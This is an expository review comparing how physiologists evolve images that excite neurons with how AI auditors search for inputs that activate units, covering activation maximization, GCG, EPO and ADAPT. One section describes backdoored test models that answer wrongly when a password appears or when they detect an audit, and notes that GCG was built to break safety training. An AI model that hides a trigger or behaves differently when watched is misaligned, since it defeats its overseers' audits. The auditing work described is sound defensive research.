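Physiologists can't show a neuron a million photographs, so in an animal it is hard to know how an evolved image compares with the best natural one. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) made this comparison for units in image classifiers. Each search used 10,000 presentations, in 500 cycles of 20 images, and had no access to the classifier's weights. They also recorded each unit's response to more than 1.4 million photographs.

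One of the units is a classifier's output for the label "goldfish". The best of 10,000 random photographs produced a response of 30.67, and the best of the whole collection, a picture of a goldfish, produced 40.55. The evolved image produced 72.42. Its activation ratio is therefore 1.79, compared with 0.76 for the best random photograph.

Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of four layers in seven classifiers. The evolved images activated units significantly more strongly than the best photographs in all but the early layers of two networks. Randomly sampling photographs was less efficient because the strongest response grew only about logarithmically with the number of photographs. In late layers, sampling worked even less well when the photographs came from only ten categories. An auditor who collects top-activating examples faces the same slow growth and the same disadvantage from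 using a narrow dataset.

An activation ratio of 1.79 shows that the photographs had not reached the unit's limit, but it doesn't show which parts of the evolved image matter. Xiao and Kreiman point out that a preferred image mixes features the unit responds to with features it tolerates, and that separating them takes further experiments.

### How the generator shapes the image

A search can only find images that its generator can produce. Xiao and Kreiman tried generators trained to reconstruct images from different layers of a classifier, and another trained on scenes instead of objects. The searches worked about equally well with all of them. An earlier version of the study, *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019), suggests that a generator needs a good set of general features but doesn't have to match the unit's own representation. However, all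 these generators came from one family, so the tests could not reveal a bias they all share.

Some of the family's biases are easy to see. Several of the images that Ponce and colleagues evolved had the same-shaped patch in the same place, right of centre. The patch also appeared in some simulated runs, and the researchers identified it as an artefact of the generator. An auditor can catch such artefacts by comparing the images evolved for unrelated units.

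Some effects of the image generator show up only in a control experiment. Rose and colleagues measured an image's complexity by the share of its frequency components needed to reconstruct it. The median rose from 0.03 for the starting images to 0.16 for the evolved ones. Simulated searches without neurons, in which the score rewarded closeness to a random code, ended with even more complex images, at about 0.20. The generator therefore accounts for the rise, rather than a preference for complexity in the neurons, whose responses kept the rise smaller than it would otherwise have been. Images evolved for units in AlexNet had a median of 0.21, close to that of the simulated searches, so their complexity may come mostly from the generator.

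The most direct test is to search for the same neuron's preferred image with two different generators. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, did this in two monkeys. DeePSim, the generator used in the earlier experiments, produces texture-like images that rarely contain whole objects, but it can reproduce an arbitrary photograph fairly faithfully. BigGAN produces photorealistic objects from codes of 256 numbers, and tends to produce an object even when the target is something else.

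The researchers ran both searches at once, mixing the images so that any change in the monkey's alertness or recording quality would affect both. They used CMA-ES for both, with a step size suited to each generator. A search counted as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive cycles was significantly above that in the first two. They kept 154 paired runs from V1, the intermediate area V4, and posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT).

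| Area | Successful texture searches | Successful object searches | Cycles to 80% of the gain, texture searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10.1 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 14.3 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | 22.1 |

An experimenter who had only BigGAN would have made no progress in V1 and might have blamed the neurons or the electrodes. Yet in all three areas, BigGAN's first object images drew stronger responses than DeePSim's first textures. In V1 and V4, the DeePSim search caught up within a few cycles and ended with stronger responses. In PIT, when both searches succeeded, both finished at 82% of the site's maximum, but the BigGAN search took 17.7 cycles to reach 80% of its gain, compared with 22.3 for DeePSim.

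The timing of the spikes still differed. In PIT, texture images produced more spikes between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and object images produced more from 110 milliseconds onwards. The search adds up the spikes between 50 and 200 milliseconds, so two images can get the same score even if they excite a site at different times.

The two generators performed equally well in monkey PIT, but in image classifiers, texture searches reached higher responses in every layer Wang and Ponce tested. This included the final classification layer, although the gap was smaller near the end of one network. An auditor of an image model who searched only among realistic objects would therefore underestimate how strongly many units can respond.

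BigGAN may be harder to steer than DeePSim. Wang and Ponce reply that DeePSim would then have done better in every area, but it did not do better in PIT. This is good evidence that the areas differ, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in V1 and V4 comes from BigGAN being harder to steer. The generators also differ in architecture, training and code length, which the researchers did not vary one at a time.

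### Local features or unrelated concepts

The two searches often ended with images that looked nothing alike. At one PIT site, DeePSim produced a curved brown surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, and the site responded about equally to both. The site might respond to two unrelated things, as units do under superposition, or to a small feature in both images, in this case the curved edge that forms the bird's neck.

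Wang and Ponce favour the second explanation. To test it, they fitted each site's firing to AlexNet's features at every location in the images and kept the region where the fit was best. The fitted weights from two searches had a median correlation of 0.13 when the searches were at the same site and 0.004 when they were at different sites. The final images from the same site were also more alike overall (similarity 0.414) than those from different sites (0.397).

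*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* provides similar evidence. Cells that prefer faces also respond to objects that look like faces to people. The study found that individual parts or local features drove these responses, and that the parts did not need to be arranged like a face.

The evidence for shared features is statistically clear but weak for any single site. The similarities have a standard deviation of about 0.08, several times the difference between the same-site and different-site averages. If they follow a bell curve, a pair of images from the same site is more alike than a pair from different sites only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most recordings also picked up several cells at once, so some of the variety at a site may come from different cells. And each search yields only the strongest image found, so it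 would miss a second, unrelated preference with a lower peak.

Wang and Ponce allow that a neuron may show superposition at certain moments in its response. Pairs of images that evoked spikes with more similar time courses tended to be more alike, with a correlation of −0.29 between the difference in timing and the similarity of the images. When two searches on a unit in an AI model produce different images, an auditor can look for a feature the images share, but should cut that feature out and test it alone before using it as the unit's label.

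### Why one neuron can look bell-shaped or ramp-shaped

Physiologists often describe a neuron by its *tuning curve*, a plot of its response as one property of the input changes. Some neurons have bell-shaped curves that peak at an intermediate value. Others, including cells that respond to faces, have ramp-shaped curves that keep rising towards one extreme. The two shapes suggest different codes, but the difference can also come from which stimuli the experimenter tests.

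A unit's response to a property x might be exp(−x²/2), which peaks at x = 0. An experimenter who tests values from −1 to 1 will see the response rise from 0.61 to 1 and fall back to 0.61. Another who tests values from 1 to 3 will see it fall from 0.61 to 0.14 to 0.01, and will report that the response decreases as x increases, missing the peak at 0.

To see whether this happens in real neurons, Wang and Ponce started from the final code z* of a BigGAN search and moved along a direction v in code space. They measured

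r(α) = f(G(z* + αv)),

where G is the generator, f is the neuron's response and α is the size of the step. They adjusted the steps so that the image changed by similar amounts along every direction, and did this in 55 experiments with four monkeys.

After searches that strongly raised the firing rate, about half of the directions changed the response significantly. Of those curves, 52% were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps. After weak searches, fewer than a quarter of the directions had a significant effect, and 25% of the curves were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. This pattern would be expected if the response is hill-shaped, with successful searches ending near the peak and weak ones ending on a slope. But the strong and weak searches came from different sessions and often different sites, so some sites may have ramp-shaped tuning and also be harder to search successfully. A better test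 would be to stop a successful search early and measure tuning at the same site before the response reaches its peak.

Ponce and colleagues also moved, resized and rotated images, and found that a neuron's ranking of the images changed more for evolved images than for natural ones. A neuron's apparent tolerance of such changes therefore depends on how strongly the test images excite it.

The same caution applies to AI models. If a latent's response rises with the formality of the text across all the auditor's examples, the response may keep rising without limit, or it may peak at a level of formality that none of the examples reaches.

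### Limits on brightness and contrast

For some units, no input inside the range the experimenter allows can be a peak, so the strongest input always lies on the boundary of that range. DiMattina and Zhang describe a theorem that guarantees this for networks in which each layer feeds the next, provided that every unit's response always rises with its summed input, no layer has more units than the one before, and the weight matrices between layers are not degenerate.

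A network with one hidden layer shows why. Let the hidden units have responses h = g(Wx) and the output be r = g(v · h), where the slope of g is always positive. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is

∇r = g′(v · h) Wᵀ D v,

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the hidden units. At a peak inside the range, ∇r would have to be zero. But the slopes are all positive and v is not zero, so D v is not zero either. Multiplying it by Wᵀ can give zero only if the rows of W are linearly dependent. Since W has no more rows than columns, its rows are independent unless it is degenerate. The gradient therefore never vanishes, and some small change to the input always raises the response. The same argument works layer by layer in deeper networks.

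When the best input lies on the boundary of the allowed inputs, it depends on the boundary's shape. Suppose a unit responds to two pixels with weights (3, 1). Under an *energy limit*, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the best input is about (0.95, 0.32), which points in the same direction as the weights. Under a *box limit*, where each pixel can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best input is (1, 1), and it would still be (1, 1) if the weights were (3, 0.01). The best input under a box limit reflects only the sign of each weight, so a pixel that barely affects the response still appears at full strength.

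This happens with real images, because screens and image files limit the brightness of each pixel separately. Ponce and colleagues worked out the best possible images for first-layer units in CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. Each colour channel of each pixel was fully on where the weight was positive and fully off where it was negative, so the images contained only eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, magenta, cyan and yellow. To show which pixels mattered, they made each one more transparent the less it contributed to the response. An auditor can use the gradient to fade pixels in the same way, or run the search under both kinds of limit and distrust whatever changes between them.

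The theorem doesn't contradict the bell-shaped curves, because it applies to inputs described by their pixels, and a straight line in code space usually corresponds to a curved path in pixel space. For example, a unit with the response r = x₁ has no peak, but as the input moves around the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, the response rises to 1 and then falls.

Many AI models break the theorem's conditions. ReLU units are flat when their summed input is negative, and many networks contain layers larger than the one before. A single extra hidden unit is enough to create a peak. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden units can compute r = s(x + 1) − s(x − 1), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This response is 0.46 at x = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. A plain sparse autoencoder latent has no peak in activation space. Once it is active, moving the activation further along its filter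 always raises its response, so a search for its strongest activation will end at whatever limit the auditor has set.

### Local peaks and ridges

A search may stop at a *local maximum*, an input that excites the neuron more than similar inputs do but isn't the strongest overall. DiMattina and Zhang note that this can happen to methods that repeatedly adjust a single input to increase the response. Genetic algorithms are less likely to get stuck because they test many scattered inputs at once, but they aren't guaranteed to find the strongest input.

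Xiao and Kreiman repeated their searches from ten other random starting points. The final response typically changed by less than 10%, and the final images were similar but not identical. They then tested codes on the straight line between the codes for two of these images. In the two deepest of the four layers they examined, the image halfway along drew a weaker response than the image at either end, but a stronger one than most photographs did.

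The dip along the straight line between the two results could mean that the unit has two separate peaks, or that a curved ridge joins the results and the line leaves it. Suppose the response is highest everywhere on a circle of radius 1 around the origin of a two-dimensional code space. Searches might end at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.71 from the centre, so its response is lower, although a path around the circle would join the two points without lowering the response. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to look for a path between the results along which the response stays constant.

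A search can reach similar final responses from many random starts and still miss the strongest possible image. Xiao and Kreiman also started searches from the 20 photographs that excited each unit most. This made no significant difference in an early layer but helped in deeper ones. In the final layer, moving from the worst photographs to middling ones, or from middling ones to the best, raised the median activation ratio by about 0.35 with one method of converting photographs into codes and by about 0.06 with another. Middling and poor photographs gave about the same results as random codes. Random starts had therefore missed stronger images in the deep layers. A physiologist seldom knows in advance which of a million photographs excites a neuron most, but an auditor can look this up for a unit, so it makes sense to start some searches from the unit's top-activating examples and others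 at random.

A real neuron may have no single best image. Ponce and colleagues say it is unclear whether their images were the strongest possible, or whether a neuron should have just one optimum. Complex cells in V1, for instance, respond equally well to a pattern in several positions.

### The luckiest of forty images

A neuron's response to the same image varies between presentations, so the image that scores highest in a search does so partly by luck. Suppose that 40 images each evoke 20 spikes on average, and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a common model of neural noise. The standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5 spikes, and the highest of the 40 counts will typically be about 30. An experimenter who reports that count will claim an image 50% stronger than the rest, even though all 40 are equally good. Over a run of 10,000 presentations, the highest count would be about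 39.

If the images really do differ, part of the top image's lead is real. For example, if their true averages also have a standard deviation of about 4.5 spikes, the highest single count will be about 34, but the image that produced it will average only about 27 on repeat showings.

The remedy is to choose the winning image with one set of responses and measure the neuron's response to it with another. Ten new presentations of an image that averages 20 spikes give an estimate with a standard error of 1.4. The search that Ponce and colleagues used gave some protection, because the ten codes kept from each cycle were scored again in the next, so a code that had scored well only by chance soon dropped out. They also tracked the average response to all 40 images in a cycle, which isn't inflated by picking out the highest counts. Two days after one of the runs, they showed the neuron its evolved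 images again, 10 to 12 times each, and those from later cycles still drew stronger responses than those from earlier cycles.

Luck can also make a whole run look successful when it wasn't. Wang and Ponce's test for success compares two consecutive cycles with the first two. If those two cycles can fall anywhere in a run of up to 60, a search has many chances to pass, so more than 1% of ineffective searches will pass at the 1% level. This can't explain the difference between the generators in V1 and V4, since the same rule applied to both.

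Noise also affects which search method works best. Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate the direction of steepest ascent from the responses to nearby codes. On noiseless units, both alternatives beat the genetic algorithm in the deeper layers. With noise added and a good image evoking about 20 spikes, the genetic algorithm did at least as well in every layer, and the simpler alternative often failed to find strong images. Nearby codes produce similar responses, and noise easily hides the small differences between them. Even when a good image evoked only five spikes, the genetic algorithm beat the best photograph for about half of the units in every layer tested except the last.

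An auditor should consider noise before copying the physiologists' choice of method. Units in an AI model have no noise, so a search can't select an input whose response was high by chance, and methods that follow the gradient become more attractive. The problem returns if the score depends on text that the model samples at random, for example if a prompt is scored on whether one answer contains a lie. The auditor then needs new samples to measure how well the winning prompt works.

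### Adaptation during the run

Many neurons respond less to an image after repeated presentations. A search makes this worse as it converges, because its images become more alike. DiMattina and Zhang point out that if the response depends on earlier images as well as the current one, the best image may be defined only for a particular sequence of earlier images.

To measure adaptation, experimenters mix in reference images that stay the same throughout the run. In Rose and colleagues' experiments, the median response to these images fell by 2 to 3 events per second in one monkey and by 5 to 7 in the other, depending on the area, while the response to the evolved images rose by 16 to 55. Because adaptation lowers responses, it can't explain the rise, and adaptation of this size makes the search look slightly less successful than it was.

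Reference images reveal only a general decline in a neuron's responses. The neuron could also adapt to features of the evolved images, and the search might then drift towards images that score well because they are new. After their searches, Wang and Ponce showed the final image more than 50 times in each of 37 sessions, mixed with variations on it. Only three channels showed a significant trend, and in all three the response rose slightly. Repetition therefore had little effect at that stage, though some adaptation may already have occurred during the search. Mixing in random images should reduce adaptation, but it leaves fewer presentations for the search.

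Repeated testing doesn't fatigue an AI model with fixed weights. But a language model's response to a prompt depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so an auditor who tries several prompts in one conversation tests each in a different context. Starting a new conversation for every prompt removes this source of error completely, whereas a physiologist can't reset a neuron before each image.

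## Searching for the strongest prompt or image in an AI model

When an AI model's weights are fixed, an auditor can search for the input that most strongly activates a unit without the noise and adaptation that complicate animal experiments. The auditor can also compute which small change to an input would raise the unit's response most. But the result still depends on where the search starts, the limits on the input, and whatever keeps the input looking natural.

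### Gradient ascent on an image

*Activation maximization* is the usual method for image models. The researcher starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's response with respect to every pixel, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Without further constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the unit but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore maximize

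f(x) − λR(x),

the general form in *Back to the Baseline* (2025). The *regularizer* R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much that counts.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reviews the common choices. Some methods penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the image between steps, or require it to keep exciting the unit when shifted or rotated. Others adjust the image's frequency components instead of its pixels. One of these, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in a dataset and adjusts only the phase, which determines where the patterns appear in the image. Image generators can also be used, but they influence how the resulting image looks, as they do in the animal experiments.

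A simple case shows what any such term does to the result. Suppose the unit is linear, f(x) = w · x, and R(x) = ½ xᵀC⁻¹x, which is small for images that are probable under a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix C. At the maximum, the gradient w − λC⁻¹x is zero, so

x = Cw/λ.

This is the direction of the uncorrected spike-triggered average. In the earlier example of two pixels with a correlation of 0.8, a unit that responds only to the first pixel gets the image (1, 0.8). A regularizer that makes images look natural can therefore bring back the bias that the covariance correction removes. The image will then include whatever usually accompanies the feature the unit responds to.

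Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Among all distributions whose average response is at least m, they choose the one closest to the distribution of natural images, p(x), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βf(x)),

where β depends on m. It makes strongly activating images more common without excluding the others. A collection of dataset images above some threshold behaves differently, because most of its members lie just above the threshold and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them. In a two-dimensional simulation with the average response held at 7, the thresholded distribution was 0.62 away from the natural one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weighted distribution 0.51.

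That method suits an auditor who wants to know what excites a unit in ordinary use. It doesn't separate correlated features. For a linear unit and Gaussian images, the average of q is βCw, which has the same bias as before.

VITAL replaces maximization with imitation of reference images. It adjusts an image until the activity in the network's layers has the same distribution as it has for the reference images, which for a hidden unit are the image patches that excite it most. It weights the activity by its relevance to the unit to keep out things like the grass around a bird. Görgün and colleagues tested whether a network recognised the images made for its own class outputs. ResNet50, a common image classifier, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, but only 29% of MACO's. MACO had maximized the score for the intended class, but an image that raises that score can raise another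 class's score more. VITAL's images are more realistic, but because the method imitates the top examples in a dataset, it is poorly suited to revealing anything the dataset lacks.

The starting image can also act as a prior. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximization to features in image-generating diffusion models. The search starts from an image the model produced while the researchers steered it with the same feature, so some of what appears in the result may come from that starting image.

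### Replacing one token at a time

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text, because a token can't be changed slightly. Some researchers have adjusted the vectors that a model assigns to tokens and then replaced each adjusted vector with the nearest real token, but the resulting prompt may barely activate the unit. Most current methods use only real tokens and use the gradient only to suggest replacements.

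Let E_a be the vector for token a, and let g be the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the vector at one position in the prompt. The estimated effect of replacing a with b is

g · (E_b − E_a).

*Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), first developed to break models' safety training, computes this estimate for every vocabulary token at every position. It shortlists a few hundred of the most promising tokens for each position, then builds a batch of candidate prompts, each with one token replaced by a random pick from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on all the candidates and keeps the best one.

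The estimate assumes that the response changes linearly from one token to the other. Suppose the vectors have a single component x and the response is exp(−(x − 1)²/2). The gradient at x = 0 is 0.61, so the estimated gain from replacing a token at 0 is 0.61 for a token at 1 and 3.03 for a token at 5. The first replacement actually raises the response by 0.39, and the second lowers it by 0.61, almost to zero.

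Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested how well the gradient estimate predicts which token replacements raise the response of latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They drew replacements from the 1,024 tokens the estimate ranked highest. Improvements came almost evenly from all of these ranks, although the largest were more common near the top. The gradient is therefore a weak guide to choosing tokens, and the search still depends on trying many candidates.

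### Fluency as a prior

Prompts from GCG are usually gibberish, mixing languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a term that favours natural text:

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · (1/n) Σᵢ H(m(t_≤i), t_i+1).

Here t is a prompt of n tokens, f(t) is the unit's response, and m(t_≤i) is a language model's prediction of the next token from the first i tokens. H is the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Its average is low for predictable text and high for gibberish.

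The right λ differs from unit to unit, so their method, *evolutionary prompt optimization* (EPO), uses several at once:

1. It starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, it uses gradients to list 512 promising tokens per position and makes 32 copies with one token replaced.
3. From all 256 copies, it selects the best one for each λ.
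4. It repeats this 300 times. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, to help the search escape from local peaks.

The result is a series of prompts that runs from fluent and weakly activating to garbled and strongly activating.

The fluency term constrains the search over prompts much as an image generator constrains the search over images. The negative of the average cross-entropy is (1/n) log p(t), where p(t) is the probability of the prompt under the language model. Maximizing L_λ is therefore the same as finding the peak of p(t) exp(nf(t)/λ), which has the same form as Zhou and colleagues' distribution. However, a generator cannot produce some images at all, while the fluency term only penalizes unlikely prompts, and the researcher can reduce that penalty by lowering λ.

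For example, suppose a latent responds only to the word "Francisco". Putting "San" in front might raise the probability of "Francisco" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, which lowers its cross-entropy by 8.5. In a 12-token prompt with λ = 1, this adds 0.7 to the objective if "San" is at least as probable as the word it replaces. The search would accept "San" even if it reduced the latent's response by 0.6, and an auditor who read the prompt might label the latent "San Francisco".

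Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to Pythia-12B, an open language model. One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example", and the search found triggers that would be hard to find in a dataset, such as the misspelling "exmaple" and the doubled phrase "ie for example". Across 60 runs from different random starts, the maximum activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, while many other kinds of prompt produced weaker ones, so an unlucky run could have led to a completely different label.

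They also compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of text, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO found stronger activations when its prompts didn't have to be fluent, but the scan found slightly stronger ones when EPO's prompts had to be about as predictable as ordinary text. Much of EPO's advantage on these directions therefore came from text unlike anything in the dataset.

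### Whether the fluency term helps

ADAPT, a study by Cardoso and colleagues, describes a search method of the same name. The method begins with a *beam search*, which builds prompts by adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability and keeps the prompts that produce the strongest activation. It then replaces tokens, alternating between candidates drawn from gradients and candidates drawn from the model's predictions. It also keeps three groups of prompts separate so that the search doesn't end up with only variations on one early success.

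The researchers tested four methods on 486 latents from six layers, chosen to vary in how often they are active, how many different tokens excite them, and how concentrated their activity is. For each latent, they divided the activation a method reached by the activation on the strongest known dataset example. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6%, and a simple beam search on 84.0%.

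They also ran GCG repeatedly from the same starting prompt on 50 mostly difficult latents. The median gap between the best and worst of three runs was 0.20 of the dataset maximum, due entirely to random choices in the search. If the results are roughly symmetric, the best of three runs beats a single run by half that gap on average, or about a tenth of the dataset maximum.

Cardoso and colleagues then tested two possible benefits of a fluency penalty. One was that it might steer the search away from poor local peaks. They added penalties of four strengths to GCG, and stronger penalties led to weaker activations across the whole set of latents. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a similar result in a different task, where the goal is to find a prompt that has the same effect on a model as a given one. Adding a fluency penalty made the match worse.

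Fluent prompts might also be easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Adding a penalty of λ = 1 to GCG did not significantly change the scores, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those from either version of GCG. Among GCG's prompts, activation strength correlated with rating at 0.645.

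These results are evidence against applying a fluency penalty throughout the search, but not against using fluency as a prior. ADAPT's beam search and half of its later changes draw on tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and ADAPT applies its own fluency penalty late in the search. The ratings are also limited because the raters had already seen an explanation of each latent and its top examples. They therefore judged whether a prompt matched a known pattern, and would have given a low score to a prompt that revealed an unknown one.

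Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, make the case for fluency. They argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur once a model is in use, and more likely to reveal patterns that generalise. Their benchmark includes 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model, and for each method it counts only the strongest prompt with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing. This rule reverses the ranking of the two older methods:

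| | Cardoso and colleagues | Graham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 486 | 205 |
| Prompts that count | All | Cross-entropy between 3 and 9 |
| EPO beats GCG | 36.8% | 92.4% |
| GCG beats EPO | 63.2% | 6.3% |

The studies also differ in their latents and settings, but much of the reversal occurred because most of GCG's prompts in ContextBench fell outside the permitted range. The two studies' results are relevant to different questions. An auditor can do without fluency, at least at first, when finding out what a latent detects, but needs prompts that ordinary users might write when testing whether those users could trigger it.

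Graham and colleagues improved EPO by having a second language model periodically rewrite its prompts. A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck when improvement requires changing several together. In their better version, the search freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some random ones, and the second model fills in the rest. This version beat standard EPO on 60% of latents and lost on 37%.

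The searches also corrected some existing labels. One latent's top dataset examples mostly featured recent celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another latent had a misleading description and responded mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o had that description and the top examples, but the prompts it wrote failed to activate the latent strongly.

Low cross-entropy doesn't guarantee sensible text. Very low values often come from repeating a word, and the measure favours bland sentences. In a separate task, the goal was to rewrite one sentence of a story about a healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which exploits the medical meaning of "rash".

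### Failed searches for hidden triggers

ContextBench also includes models trained to behave badly when a trigger is present, a problem an auditor might fear in a real model. Some gave wrong answers to science questions whenever the prompt contained a password. Graham and colleagues searched for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, but neither found a password of two or three tokens. There are billions of possible two-token passwords, and half a password may not make wrong answers any more likely.

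Another model gave wrong answers when the text suggested that it was being audited. Searching for prompts based on its answers didn't recover that trigger either. But when the researchers trained a linear probe to detect the trigger and searched for prompts that activated it, they elicited the bad behaviour in nearly 100% of cases. A good internal target can make the search far more effective. However, they trained the probe on examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have. Failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

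### Strong activation by an unusual route

A prompt that strongly activates a latent may do so in a way that natural text never does. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied prompts that a GCG-based search had optimized to reproduce a model's response to a natural prompt. In the two models whose training text they could examine, the optimized prompts contained rarer tokens than the natural ones, spread more evenly over the vocabulary. Across a range of open models, simple classifiers could distinguish the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy using a few components of the model's activations.

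The difference may not mean that a separate mechanism handles optimized prompts. When Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive components to zero, the model's predictions changed by similar amounts for both kinds of prompt in most layers. Their searches targeted the model's output rather than a latent, so the findings apply to latent searches only by analogy.

Superposition is a reason to expect that searches for prompts that activate a latent will also find unusual ways to activate it. Suppose a latent's filter overlaps slightly with ten unrelated features, and each adds 0.1 to the latent's input. Natural text rarely contains more than one or two of them. An optimized prompt can contain all ten, which together add 1, as much as the latent's own feature might. Cardoso and colleagues expect such interference mainly at low activations, and their ratings are consistent with this. Prompts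 that activated a latent more strongly than the best dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable, while weaker prompts were less reliably so.

### Predicting a unit's response from examples

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that natural images helped people predict a unit's responses better than synthetic images optimized to excite it. One would expect the opposite, because a photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur and grass, while an optimized image should contain only what excites the unit. Participants saw images that excited a unit in an image classifier, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 92% of the time with natural examples and 82% with synthetic ones, where guessing would give 50%.

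The test favours natural examples because the new photographs came from the same dataset. If a unit responds to eyes and its examples are all dogs, a participant who picks the dog will usually be right without knowing that the unit responds to eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made this shortcut less useful by showing participants two versions of the same photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asking which version excited the unit more. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with natural images and other alternatives, and 60% with no examples. Natural images no longer had an advantage over synthetic ones, which did about as well.

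The first result also held for newer classifiers. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine models, and natural examples were more helpful than synthetic images in all nine. One model had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images. Its synthetic images helped people more than those of the ordinary version, but still less than natural examples did.

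Better methods may narrow the gap. In a study with 174 participants, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that the choice of visualization method affected how well people predicted a classifier's responses, and that a vision transformer was harder to interpret than two older kinds of network. Görgün and colleagues' 58 participants described VITAL's images much more accurately than images from earlier methods. But naming what an image shows is easier than predicting a unit's response, so their study doesn't show whether VITAL's images help people more than photographs do.

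### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined whether synthetic images activate a network in the same way as natural ones. They made images for the class outputs of Inception-V1, a standard classifier, and compared the activity that these images and photographs of the same class produced in each layer. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0. The similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same class was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

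The low similarity extended to layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good image of a cat should produce some of the same activity as a photograph of one. Different activity in early layers would be harmless if the images differed only in texture. The test covered only one visualization method and one network, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend running it on every new method.

Researchers have also proved limits on what anyone can infer from a unit's strongest and weakest inputs, even when the exact responses to both are known. Between 0 and 1, the functions x and x¹⁰⁰ have the same minimum at 0 and the same maximum at 1, but at 0.9 the first equals 0.9 and the second about 0.00003. The proofs cover neural networks in general, as well as functions that always rise with their inputs. In both cases, no method that predicts other responses from only the two extremes can guarantee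 a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest response.

The inputs that produce the highest and lowest responses are not enough to identify even a linear unit if it has more than one input variable. If each pixel can range from 0 to 1, then 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). But at (1, 0), the first unit's response is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

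Synthetic images can still be useful, although the proofs rule out a guarantee. Real units are not worst cases, and Borowski and colleagues' participants did far better than chance with these images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using them to explore what a unit might respond to, but not to confirm it. Auditors have another reason for caution, because someone who controls a model can change what these images show while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

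### A procedure for an auditor

The following procedure applies to prompts and, with small changes, to images.

1. Run the model on a large dataset and record the strongest response of each unit of interest. One pass serves every unit at once, whereas a search has to be repeated for each. At about 80 seconds per run, the time in Cardoso and colleagues' tests, a single search for each of 16,000 latents would take one graphics processor 15 days.
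2. Start some searches from random tokens, some from text written by the model, and some from the unit's top dataset examples. In Cardoso and colleagues' tests, model-written text led to a stronger result than random tokens in 62% of comparisons, which is too small an advantage to justify using only one kind of start.
3. Search without a fluency term, then with at least two values of λ, and if possible measure fluency with a second language model. Different priors can lead to inputs that look unrelated, as the two image generators did in Wang and Ponce's monkey experiments. Features that appear under every prior are more likely to come from the unit.
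4. Vary the limits, since a unit may have no peak inside them. For text, the main limit is length: a latent that depends on a paragraph of context may never reach its maximum in ten tokens.
5. Compute the activation ratio. If it is below 1, the search has failed, because the dataset already contains a stronger input. If it is above 1, check whether the prompt could plausibly occur in use.
6. Replace the tokens of the best prompts one at a time. Thompson and colleagues did this with 32 alternatives at each position, which showed which tokens the activation depended on and which were filler.

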